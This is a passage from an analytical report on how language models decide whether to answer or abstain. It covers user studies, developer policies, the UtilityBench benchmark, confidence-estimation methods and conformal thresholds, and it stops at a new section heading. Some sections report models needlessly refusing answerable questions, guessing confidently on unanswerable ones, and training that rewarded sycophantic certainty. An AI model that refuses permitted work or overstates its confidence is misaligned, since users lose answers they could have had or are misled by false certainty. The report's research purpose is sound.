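Paying participants for accuracy and penalising errors made them seek and follow the advice less and decline more often, though they still declined far less than those who had no AI. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people do better or worse with AI overall. They do show that a confidently wrong answer can lead people to commit when they would otherwise have stayed undecided. A user may therefore set L at 1 because they assume they will notice mistakes, and then fail to notice them.

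Hedged wording can make people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies used phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A small difference in wording may therefore determine whether a hedge reduces the harm from an error enough to be worth including.

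Separate confidence labels are less dependable. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, covering gardening, mathematical and medical questions. Labels showing the AI's confidence or its sources changed first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People also disagreed about what the AI's confidence meant. They were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label, so a deployer could not assume that "80 percent confident" would have the same effect on a drug question as on a gardening question.

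People's preference for confidence also affects how developers train models. Typically, raters compare pairs of replies, and developers use the choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer. They then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined such comparisons and found that people were biased against replies expressing uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favoured replies with high stated confidence regardless of quality.

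A rater loses nothing by preferring a confident answer that turns out to be wrong. Training a model on raters' preferences therefore tends to build in a low penalty for errors, which neither the user nor the deployer chose.

It is less clear how far this damages a model's calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested an extreme version on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The training rewarded agreement with planted wrong answers and gave a bonus for sounding certain. Despite the paper's title, the results do not show a collapse. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The test measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so it could have missed a change in how certain the model sounded in conversation.

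### What the developers have written

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish rules that affect who gets to set the threshold. OpenAI's latest *Model Spec* dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the company has reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The revision also drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

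OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Developers are the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models, called deployers in this report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this order of command essentially unchanged and notes that the rules OpenAI calls guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Many of the cases that fall between a user's threshold and a deployer's are hard.

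A rule's level determines who can relax it. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in an earlier edition of the spec, so a user who asked for a quick best guess could reasonably get one with few caveats. The rule against giving regulated advice, such as a firm diagnosis, was at developer level, so a deployer could relax it but a user could not.

That rule still allows the assistant to give a useful answer. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI gave the example of a user who gets dizzy on standing up. The approved reply names orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure, as the typical explanation, lists common causes, and explains when to see a doctor. OpenAI marked the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. It also rejected a reply to an investment question that cited the lack of a licence and offered only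 general considerations. The approved replies to the two questions are more useful than a refusal but commit to less than a diagnosis or a stock tip.

The same edition barred the assistant from silently applying a deployer's instructions if they materially changed an answer and doing so would mislead the user, unless the deployer had explicitly marked them confidential. For example, an assistant restricted to metric units should tell a user who asks for miles that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, an assistant held to a deployer's strict threshold for answering should say that it can't confirm an answer in that deployment, instead of pretending to have no idea. But a deployer could avoid this requirement by marking its threshold confidential.

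Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that, whatever a deployer instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. The constitution also counts needless caveats as a fault and says that unhelpfulness has real downsides. An airline could therefore require Claude to be especially sure before answering questions about refunds, but it should not have Claude disguise a refusal as a vague answer, because the constitution objects to deliberate vagueness.

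### Putting a price on 15,000 errors

Under these policies, models should be more careful when more is at stake. Testing this requires a cost for each question, which Lei and colleagues assigned in UtilityBench. Half of its 15,000 questions are answerable and come from 17 existing datasets in areas such as medicine, law and coding. For the other half, which come from AbstentionBench, the model should decline, ask for missing information or correct a false premise.

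The researchers set the error penalties by giving language models about 18,750 groups of four questions. In each group, the judging model picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, if an ordinary adult relied on it. Two models judged each group, and others joined if they disagreed. The researchers then used a statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model to combine these choices into one scale. They set the middle question's penalty at 2, citing evidence that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The penalties run from 0.07 to 104.7, with an average of 5.1.

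A right answer or a correct refusal scores 1, and a needless refusal loses 2. The overall measure, UtilityAUC, ranks a model's replies by a score that reflects its willingness to give them. For every cutoff from none to all, it keeps the top-ranked replies and replaces the rest with abstentions. The model's utility score is the area under the resulting curve, rescaled so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. In the main comparison, the willingness score was 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal.

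All 20 models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and with a hint to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Utility score | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 62% | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.820 | 61% | 90% | 27% |
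| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | 72% | 87% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70% | 82% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.773 | 67% | 84% | 15% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.768 | 68% | 85% | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.765 | 63% | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.757 | 61% | 88% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.753 | 56% | 88% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.751 | 55% | 87% | 24% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.748 | 60% | 82% | 18% |
| GLM-5 | 0.743 | 59% | 86% | 18% |
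| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 61% | 80% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75% | 62% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.727 | 58% | 86% | 16% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 0.719 | 65% | 77% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.717 | 68% | 74% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.699 | 61% | 79% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.668 | 66% | 76% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 60% | 59% | 9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly but scored slightly below the older GPT-5. According to the published rates, Sol gave more right answers than GPT-5 on answerable questions, fewer wrong ones (22 percent against 25) and fewer needless refusals. But it answered 38 percent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 20 percent for GPT-5. Its lower score therefore comes mostly, perhaps entirely, from questions that have no good answer as posed.

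If every error carried UtilityBench's average penalty of 5.1, Sol would earn more utility per question than GPT-5 whenever fewer than about a third of questions were unanswerable. UtilityBench sets that share at half, but a company whose customers mostly ask complete questions could reasonably prefer Sol.

The best-scoring models also leave users without some answers that were available. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined 23 percent of the answerable questions, including one about what kind of drink two cocktails had in common, after a passage that described both as cocktails, and one about when evidence counts as hearsay, which has a standard legal definition. Gemini 3 Flash scored nearly as high while declining only 10 percent.

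Lei and colleagues compared Sol with Gemini 3.6 Flash by subject and found that each seemed to keep much the same willingness to answer as the consequences of errors became more serious, in effect using one threshold for every subject. Sol did better than Gemini where those consequences were minor and worse where they were severe.

Letting the four tested models reason before replying raised their accuracy but made them less likely to decline questions they should have declined.

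| Model | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: declined | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, off to high | 61% → 77% | 79% → 63% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off to on | 58% → 76% | 86% → 68% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, off to on | 68% → 75% | 85% → 76% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5, off to on | 60% → 74% | 82% → 58% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

A deployer can change this behaviour with a short instruction. With no added prompt, the same four models answered more than 70 percent of all questions, although they should have declined half. The hint about confidence raised every utility score by 0.07 to 0.13. Telling the models to weigh the consequences of an error themselves worked less well than the hint for three of the four, and it barely improved Qwen 3.7 Plus's score over no added prompt. Models that judge the stakes of individual questions poorly need someone else to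 specify how serious an error would be.

Whether models should have supplied the costs in UtilityBench is a fair question. To check those costs, the researchers had 25 master's and doctoral students judge 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The students' and models' rankings had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. They also agreed within groups of questions from the same source, so the judges weren't just placing medicine above trivia. This is fairly good evidence about which errors are worse. Six of the seven judging models were also among the 20 models or close variants of them, but this overlap is a smaller concern than it looks because they judged questions and never their own answers.

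The sizes of the penalties are much less certain. The Bradley–Terry method measures how consistently judges pick one error as worse than another, not how much worse it is. If judges always agreed that losing £20 is worse than losing £10, the method could set the first penalty at far more than double the second. The students' choices went through the same method, so their agreement doesn't show that the sizes are right.

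The choice of 2 as the penalty for the middle question matters even more. Because the penalty for refusing is also 2, a model should answer half the benchmark's questions, if they are answerable, however weak its guess. If the middle penalty were 10, the confidence threshold for answering the middle question would be 73 percent instead of zero. The comparisons provide no basis for choosing between a penalty of 2 and one of 10.

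The costs also fall on different parties. The error penalties assume an ordinary adult who relies on the answer, so they mostly reflect the user's costs. The refusal cost represents the limited capacity of a support desk or another system to deal with the people turned away, so it is closer to the deployer's cost. Third parties are easy to overlook. One question names two women who approached a man in a bar and asks which was a prostitute, with no evidence about either, and Sol picked one of them. The benchmark gives that error a penalty of 4.4, slightly less than the 4.8 for getting the definition of hearsay wrong, but the woman Sol picked might set it much higher.

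### Can an assistant leave the values to others?

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot simply stick to the facts, because accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, whether or not they notice making it. Philosophers of science debated this in the 1950s, and a similar question arises for an assistant when people disagree about the costs of its mistakes. Rudner reasoned that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

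An assistant that gives a plain answer at 80 percent confidence is also acting as though L, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is at most 4, assuming that declining does neither harm nor good. That figure results from people's choices, perhaps those of raters who liked confident replies. A developer who leaves L unstated is still making a value judgement.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let the people who have to act apply their own values. He pointed out that a scientist can't know every use people will make of a result, and different uses need different levels of certainty.

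Stating a probability suits an assistant, since it often doesn't know why someone is asking. If it says "about 80 percent likely", the customer, whose threshold is 25 percent, can act on the answer, and the airline, whose threshold is 94.5 percent, can treat it as unconfirmed, each according to its own costs.

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. To report that a hypothesis is 80 percent probable, the scientist must accept that 80 percent is the right figure, and that also seems to need a value judgement. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 80 percent confident is just a state of belief and doesn't require accepting a further claim. That seems right about belief, but an assistant also has to report its figure, so it must decide whether a quick estimate is good enough or needs more checking. It should check more carefully when the stakes are higher, as with a drug dose compared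 with a quiz answer, but the stakes should not change the figure itself.

Jeffrey's approach also depends on users being able to use a probability. Augenstein's participants disagreed about what an AI's confidence meant, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants became less willing to suspend judgement as soon as they saw an answer. Where people misread the number, the developer has to choose wording with its likely effect in mind, and that choice again depends on values. Some assistants also act as well as advise. One that books travel can report an 80 percent chance that a fare is refundable, but it must then buy the ticket, ask or hold off, and it needs somebody's L to decide which.

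## Estimating whether an answer is right, and releasing it above a threshold

Once somebody has decided how bad each outcome would be, the assistant needs an estimate of the probability that its answer is right, to compare with the resulting threshold. A language model doesn't provide this estimate, so researchers have to extract a score that tends to be higher for right answers, convert it into a probability, and check that probability on questions whose answers they know.

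The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, with ties counting as half. Random scores get about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gets 1. Because only the order matters, a model that reported 99 percent on every right answer and 98 percent on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but be badly calibrated.

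### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The confidence score that is easiest to compute comes from the probabilities of the tokens it chose. If the two tokens of an answer had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of that exact wording is their product, 0.36. Long answers nearly always score low on this measure, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities, which here gives 0.6 per token when converted back to a probability. For a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities of the option letters.

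The score measures how predictable the wording is, which depends only partly on whether the answer is true. A model that might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra" divides its probability among the three, so each can score low even when almost all of the model's likely answers name the same city. A popular misconception can score high because its wording is very predictable. Outsiders also can't see these probabilities for many widely used models.

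The probability of the final letter is also harder to interpret for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working may have already settled the answer, in which case the letter's probability reflects little of any earlier doubt. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, treats this probability as only a partial guide for these models.

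### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another method is to show the model the question and its proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is true or false. Researchers ignore the reply itself and read the scores that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next token. If z is the first score minus the second, the confidence is

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For example, a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent. The model judges the finished answer, which avoids the problem of equivalent wordings. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for this method, using Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. That is useful but far from perfect.

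A model that has learned a falsehood will often rate it as true when asked, so this second look is not an independent check. The numbers also tend to be much too high. The order of the two options can affect the result, so *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) averages over both orders. A variant called P(IK), for "I know", has the model estimate whether it knows the answer before it answers. This could avoid generating an answer that the system would only withhold, but the model then has no answer to inspect.

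### Percentages the model states

Anyone can ask a model how confident it is in an answer, as a percentage, without access to its internals, but some models give almost the same number every time. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, more than 98 percent of its replies were 100, so no threshold could do much to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

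Even when the percentages vary, it is unclear what they measure. Kumaran had eight models answer questions ranging from short factual ones to expert-level problems. In a separate step, the models rated their confidence without being told that another task would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know".

Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 AUROC on average. If it were simply an estimate of correctness, we might expect it to predict both about equally well. In the four non-reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Token probabilities did not reliably predict the choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

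If a model commits whenever its confidence exceeds some level, its confidence will predict commitment better than correctness, even if it reflects only evidence about the answer. To test whether the ratings reflect anything else, Kumaran removed the part of the non-reasoning models' confidence ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted whether it was right no better than chance, at 0.49. Kumaran concludes that the ratings partly reflect a readiness to commit.

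I find this fairly convincing for the non-reasoning models.

It is weaker for reasoning models, because the test relies on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence about the answer, and in these models they often don't. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven comparisons where both were available.

Evidence from inside the models also supports this. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity just after the answer predicted its later decision whether to answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen any instructions about that decision. A similar classifier for correctness reached only about 0.66. Stated confidence is therefore not a fully independent check on a model's decision to answer.

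### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer if asked again. Suppose it answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The simplest score is the share of replies that agree with the most common answer, which is 70 percent.

Semantic entropy uses the whole spread. A program first groups the replies by meaning, so that different wordings of "Canberra" count together, and then computes

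−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Ten matching replies would give an entropy of 0 and ten different ones 2.30, so lower entropy means higher confidence. The two scores can conflict. An even split between Canberra and Sydney has an entropy of 0.69, which indicates more confidence than 0.80, even though each city gets only half the replies.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared these signals on three open models and three sets of factual questions. When the same number of answers was withheld using each signal, 59 percent of those withheld using average token probability were wrong, compared with 85 percent using semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was much better, but it requires generating several extra answers to every question and comparing their meanings. It also can't detect an error that the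 model makes consistently. For example, a model that has learned that Australia's capital is Sydney may give that answer every time.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. To build one, researchers record the activations for many questions, mark the model's answers right or wrong, and fit the probe to those marks. Once built, the probe adds very little computation to each answer.

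Probes were the most consistent signal in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, although semantic entropy beat them on two question sets for one of the models. Probes seem to work better on larger models. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, predicted correctness from activations at the end of the question, before the answer began. The AUROC was about 0.6 for models with 2 and 3 billion parameters and 0.80 to 0.88 for models with 7 to 14 billion.

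Only someone with access to the activations can build a probe, and a new version of the model needs a new probe. The probe may also learn to detect something that merely correlates with correctness. If most of the hard training questions happen to be about chemistry, it can do well in training by detecting chemistry, then misjudge correct answers to easy chemistry questions as wrong.

### Ranking answers and releasing the best

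Any of these scores can rank a model's answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that can reject an input, and named the exchange of coverage for accuracy the risk-coverage trade-off. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* describes such a classifier as two functions, f, which produces an answer, and g, which returns 1 to release it or 0 to output "I don't know", so coverage is the average value of g. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the approach to deep neural networks in 2017.

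Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. The last two columns show the result of releasing each row's answer along with all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 92% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 88% | Wrong | 40% | 25.0% |
| 83% | Right | 50% | 20.0% |
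| 78% | Right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 66% | Wrong | 70% | 28.6% |
| 61% | Right | 80% | 25.0% |
| 45% | Wrong | 90% | 33.3% |
| 30% | Wrong | 100% | 40.0% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. It isn't smooth, because each wrong answer pushes the risk up and each right answer dilutes it again. With ten equal steps, the area under the curve is the average of the ten risks:

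(0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.167 + 0.286 + 0.25 + 0.333 + 0.4) / 10 ≈ 0.189

Lower is better. A perfect ordering, with all six right answers first, would score 0.113, and a random ordering would average 0.4. (The AUROC here is 0.83, since the right answer ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs.)

The area depends on how many answers are right as well as on their order. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model purely for accuracy often reduced the area even when the model's confidence scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The area also averages over every level of coverage, including levels nobody would choose.

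Where to stop on the curve depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. At L = 3, releasing the top three answers, all correct, earns 3 points, while releasing six, five of them correct, earns 5 − 3 = 2. At L = 1, releasing three still earns 3 points, but releasing six earns 5 − 1 = 4.

The curve also allows a fair comparison between systems that answer different shares of questions, because readers can compare their error rates at the same coverage. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one system answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The second system might also get 99 percent right if it answered only the 5 percent of questions on which its confidence is highest.

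### Turning a score into a probability

Ranking the answers by confidence is enough if the goal is to release the top 30 percent. To apply Chow's rule, the system needs confidence scores that match how often its answers are right. The ten scores in the table average 73.5 percent, but only 60 percent of the answers are right.

Recalibration corrects this with questions that played no part in producing the score. Terven and colleagues used 500 such questions to fit two numbers, α and β, in

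p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αz + β)))

where z is the same difference between the scores for "True" and "False". If α were 0.5 and β were −0.5, a raw confidence of 95 percent would become 73 percent.

They measured the improvement with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The raw P(True) scored 0.314 on TriviaQA, worse than the 0.25 from reporting 50 percent every time. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.189. The AUROC stayed at 0.78 because recalibration changed the probabilities but not their order.

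Recalibration can't add information that the score lacks. At a threshold of 0.85, the recalibrated filter released only two of 2,000 answers. Both were right, but the system would have been almost useless to a user. Training a separate selector to judge the answers worked better because it can also change how they are ranked.

Isotonic regression is a more flexible correction. It replaces each score with the share of right answers among similar scores, merging neighbours wherever a higher score would otherwise get a lower probability. For the ten answers above, it gives the top three a probability of 100 percent, the next three 67 percent...

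The correction assigns a probability of 100 percent to three answers, 50 percent to two others, and 0 to the last two. A threshold of 75 percent would then release three answers instead of six, which is the better choice at L = 3. But three answers are far too few to justify a probability of 100 percent, and a correction will always look good when tested on the same answers used to make it.

Moon measured how many marked answers the correction needs, using the open model OLMo 3 7B at L = 3. A filter based on raw P(True) scored 0.89 points per question less than declining everything. After recalibration on 100 marked answers, it still scored 0.04 less. It scored 0.02 more with 200 marked answers and 0.04 more with 2,540, so a few hundred gave most of the improvement in this case.

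Moon also traced some overconfidence to training on preferred replies. In four families of open models, this training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average and left accuracy almost unchanged. Dividing the models' scores by one fitted number, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities removed most of the increase. This overconfidence is mainly an error of scale, which is much easier to fix than a poor ranking of answers by confidence.

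### Thresholds with a guarantee

A recalibrated probability is still an estimate. Conformal methods set the threshold so that a particular error rate stays below a chosen limit, whether or not the confidence scores are calibrated.

Suppose a company wants its assistant to give wrong answers to at most 10 percent of questions. The company collects 99 questions, has the model answer all of them, and marks the answers. It then lists the wrong answers from most to least confident and sets the threshold at the confidence of the tenth. The assistant then releases only answers with confidence above the threshold.

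This works because the assistant will release a wrong answer to the next user's question only if that answer is among the ten most confident wrong answers to all 100 questions, the 99 plus the new one. At most ten questions can have such an answer. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the chance that the assistant releases a wrong answer to it is at most 10 percent.

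The 10 percent is a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines. If it answers only 20 percent of questions, half its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Terven and colleagues point out this difference, and their results illustrate it, although they did not use a conformal threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, their recalibrated filter answered 40.2 percent of the TriviaQA questions and got 23 percent of those wrong. That is 9.2 percent of all questions, which would satisfy the company's limit. A user who assumed that the limit applied to the answers they saw would greatly underestimate how many of them were wrong.

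A limit on selective risk needs a different calculation. The company can choose a threshold using one set of questions, then keep that threshold and count the errors among the answers released on a second set. If it finds no errors in 59 answers, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the selective risk is below 5 percent, because a system with a 5 percent error rate would get 59 in a row right less than 5 percent of the time. The second set has to be new, because anyone who tries enough thresholds on the same questions will eventually find one that looks safe by luck.

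The conformal limit holds on average over possible sets of 99 questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through more errors. The second method instead gives 95 percent confidence in the particular threshold it tested. Neither guarantee applies to a single answer or subject.

### When the questions change

Both guarantees and ordinary recalibration require future questions to resemble the ones used for testing. Terven and colleagues took the filter they had calibrated on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a collection of questions people had typed into Google.

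| At a threshold of 0.65 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40.2% | 21.2% |
| Selective risk | 23.0% | 63.2% |
| Points per question, compared with declining everything | +0.14 | −0.17 |

A filter that releases only answers with an estimated probability of being right above 65 percent should be wrong less than 35 percent of the time. On NQ-Open it was wrong 63 percent of the time. Coverage roughly halved on the new questions, so the confidence scores did fall, but not nearly enough. The automatic grader overcounted errors somewhat because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A partial human review found right answers that it had marked wrong in both collections.

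The direction of the change matters too. Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA, whose questions range from famous subjects to very obscure ones. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter answered 29 percent of the questions and did worse than declining them all. With the datasets swapped, the filter was too cautious instead.

A company that calibrates its assistant on a public quiz and then uses it to answer customers should expect this kind of problem. It would do better to calibrate the assistant by grading its answers to a few hundred real customer questions, and to do so again when its products or customers change.

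### Questions that have no answer

All of these signals depend on the question having a right answer. AbstentionBench has more than 35,000 questions, from 20 datasets, that a model should not answer definitively. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on them, and the results ranged from nearly always abstaining on one set of unsolved problems to almost never abstaining on a set of medical questions.

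Among versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to the average. Two models trained for reasoning did worse, abstaining 24 percent less often on average than the models they were built from, although they solved more of the answerable problems. In their written reasoning, they often expressed doubt or invented the missing information before giving a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

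Those models are now old. An 8-billion-parameter model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human markers 88 percent of the time. But the effect of reasoning has persisted. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 on 6,069 instructions for robots, each with an image, and found that more reasoning led to less abstention. Lei and colleagues saw the same tendency in all four models they tested with and without reasoning.

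A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model has detected that a question's right answer is missing. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic research and always let them abstain. They then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. With the right answer present, abstention rates had ranged from 0 to 63 percent, so the models differed far more in how often they generally abstained than in how they responded to the change.

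Some current models do much better on other tasks. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of 36 attempts at questions with too little evidence to answer, and in only 4 percent of attempts at answerable recognition questions. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 attempts at the unanswerable questions but also in 39 percent of attempts at the answerable ones, usually after two tool calls and without looking at an image, so its abstentions on the answerable questions had more to do with stopping early than with a lack of evidence.

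Extra detail in a question can also make it harder for a model to notice that information is missing. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested ten models that answered using retrieved pages. They correctly abstained on 57 percent of unanswerable questions when they saw the question alone, and on 51 percent when it came with a scenario about a player's situation. They attempted answerable questions about as often in both cases.

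### Why one confidence score is not enough

Wagner examined whether a single score can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Five open models answered questions from SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. Token probabilities were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but about the same for wrong answers as for answers to unanswerable questions. Even a classifier trained on the token probabilities separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, while a probe on the activations reached 0.97 to 0.99.

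The probe's figures are less impressive than they look, because the unanswerable questions in SelfAware tend to be about different topics, such as philosophy. A classifier that saw only which words appeared in each question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. There, the words alone gave 0.59, token probabilities 0.50 to 0.58, asking the models directly about the premise at best 0.67, and trained probes 0.69 to 0.73. The activations contain some information about answerability that the other signals lack, but much less than the first test suggested. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but often leave this out of their answers.

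Even a moderately predictive signal can be useful. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74 percent of the false premises but also 57 percent of the sound ones. Giving that instruction only for the questions that the probe scored as most likely to contain a false premise lowered those rates to 42 and 14 percent. The model missed more false premises, but with equal numbers of sound and false premises, the share of its challenges that were justified rose from 56 to 75 percent.

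Wagner's system answers only if the answerability score passes one threshold and its confidence in the answer passes another. Wagner allowed the system to answer at most 15 percent of unanswerable questions and to release at most 50 percent of its wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner used one part of the data to choose the thresholds, a second to certify with 90 percent confidence that both limits held, and a third to count how many of the model's right answers were released.

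| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B: right answers released | Certified | Qwen2.5 14B: right answers released | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 5 of 16 | Yes | 7 of 17 | No |
| Answerability threshold only | 7 of 16 | Yes | 6 of 17 | Yes |
| Both signals combined in one score | 13 of 16 | Yes | 8 of 17 | No |
| Two thresholds | 12 of 16 | Yes | 8 of 17 | Yes |

On Llama, Wagner reports these results as 75 percent coverage for two thresholds and 31 percent for confidence alone. Coverage here means the share of right answers released, not the share of all questions answered. The test had only 16 right answers, so the gap is seven answers, and the combined score released one more right answer than the two thresholds. In the abstract, Wagner also calls the two-threshold rule the only one to pass certification on the 14-billion-parameter model, but in the paper's results the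 answerability threshold passes too.

The limits are loose. Llama got 42 percent of the answerable questions right. With 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions, releasing three quarters of its right answers would give users about 47 right answers, while the limits would permit about 66 wrong ones. The system did much better than the limits required on the certification data, where it released 3 of 18 wrong answers and answered none of 41 unanswerable questions. But no stricter limit on wrong answers passed, partly because there were so few examples. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random divisions of the data, Llama's system passed 68 times and the smallest model's system only 18 times.

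Using two scores, one for whether a question is answerable and one for whether the answer is right if it is, can help an assistant decide what to do instead of answering, even if it doesn't lead to more answers being released. If both scores were calibrated, their product would be the overall probability of being right, and one threshold on that product would be enough to decide whether to release an answer when every error is equally bad. Suppose one question is 60 percent likely to be answerable, and the model's answer is 95 percent likely to be right if it is. For another question the figures are 95 and 60 percent. Both products are 57 percent, so a single score wouldn't distinguish the two questions. But the assistant should probably ask the first user what they meant, and look something up for the second.

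## How scoring rewards guessing, and whether models heed stated penalties

Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. In OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that this scoring helps explain why models still guess despite so much work to stop them. They propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. That can only help if models respond to stated penalties, and the experimental results on this seem at first to conflict.

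### Why a guess never loses

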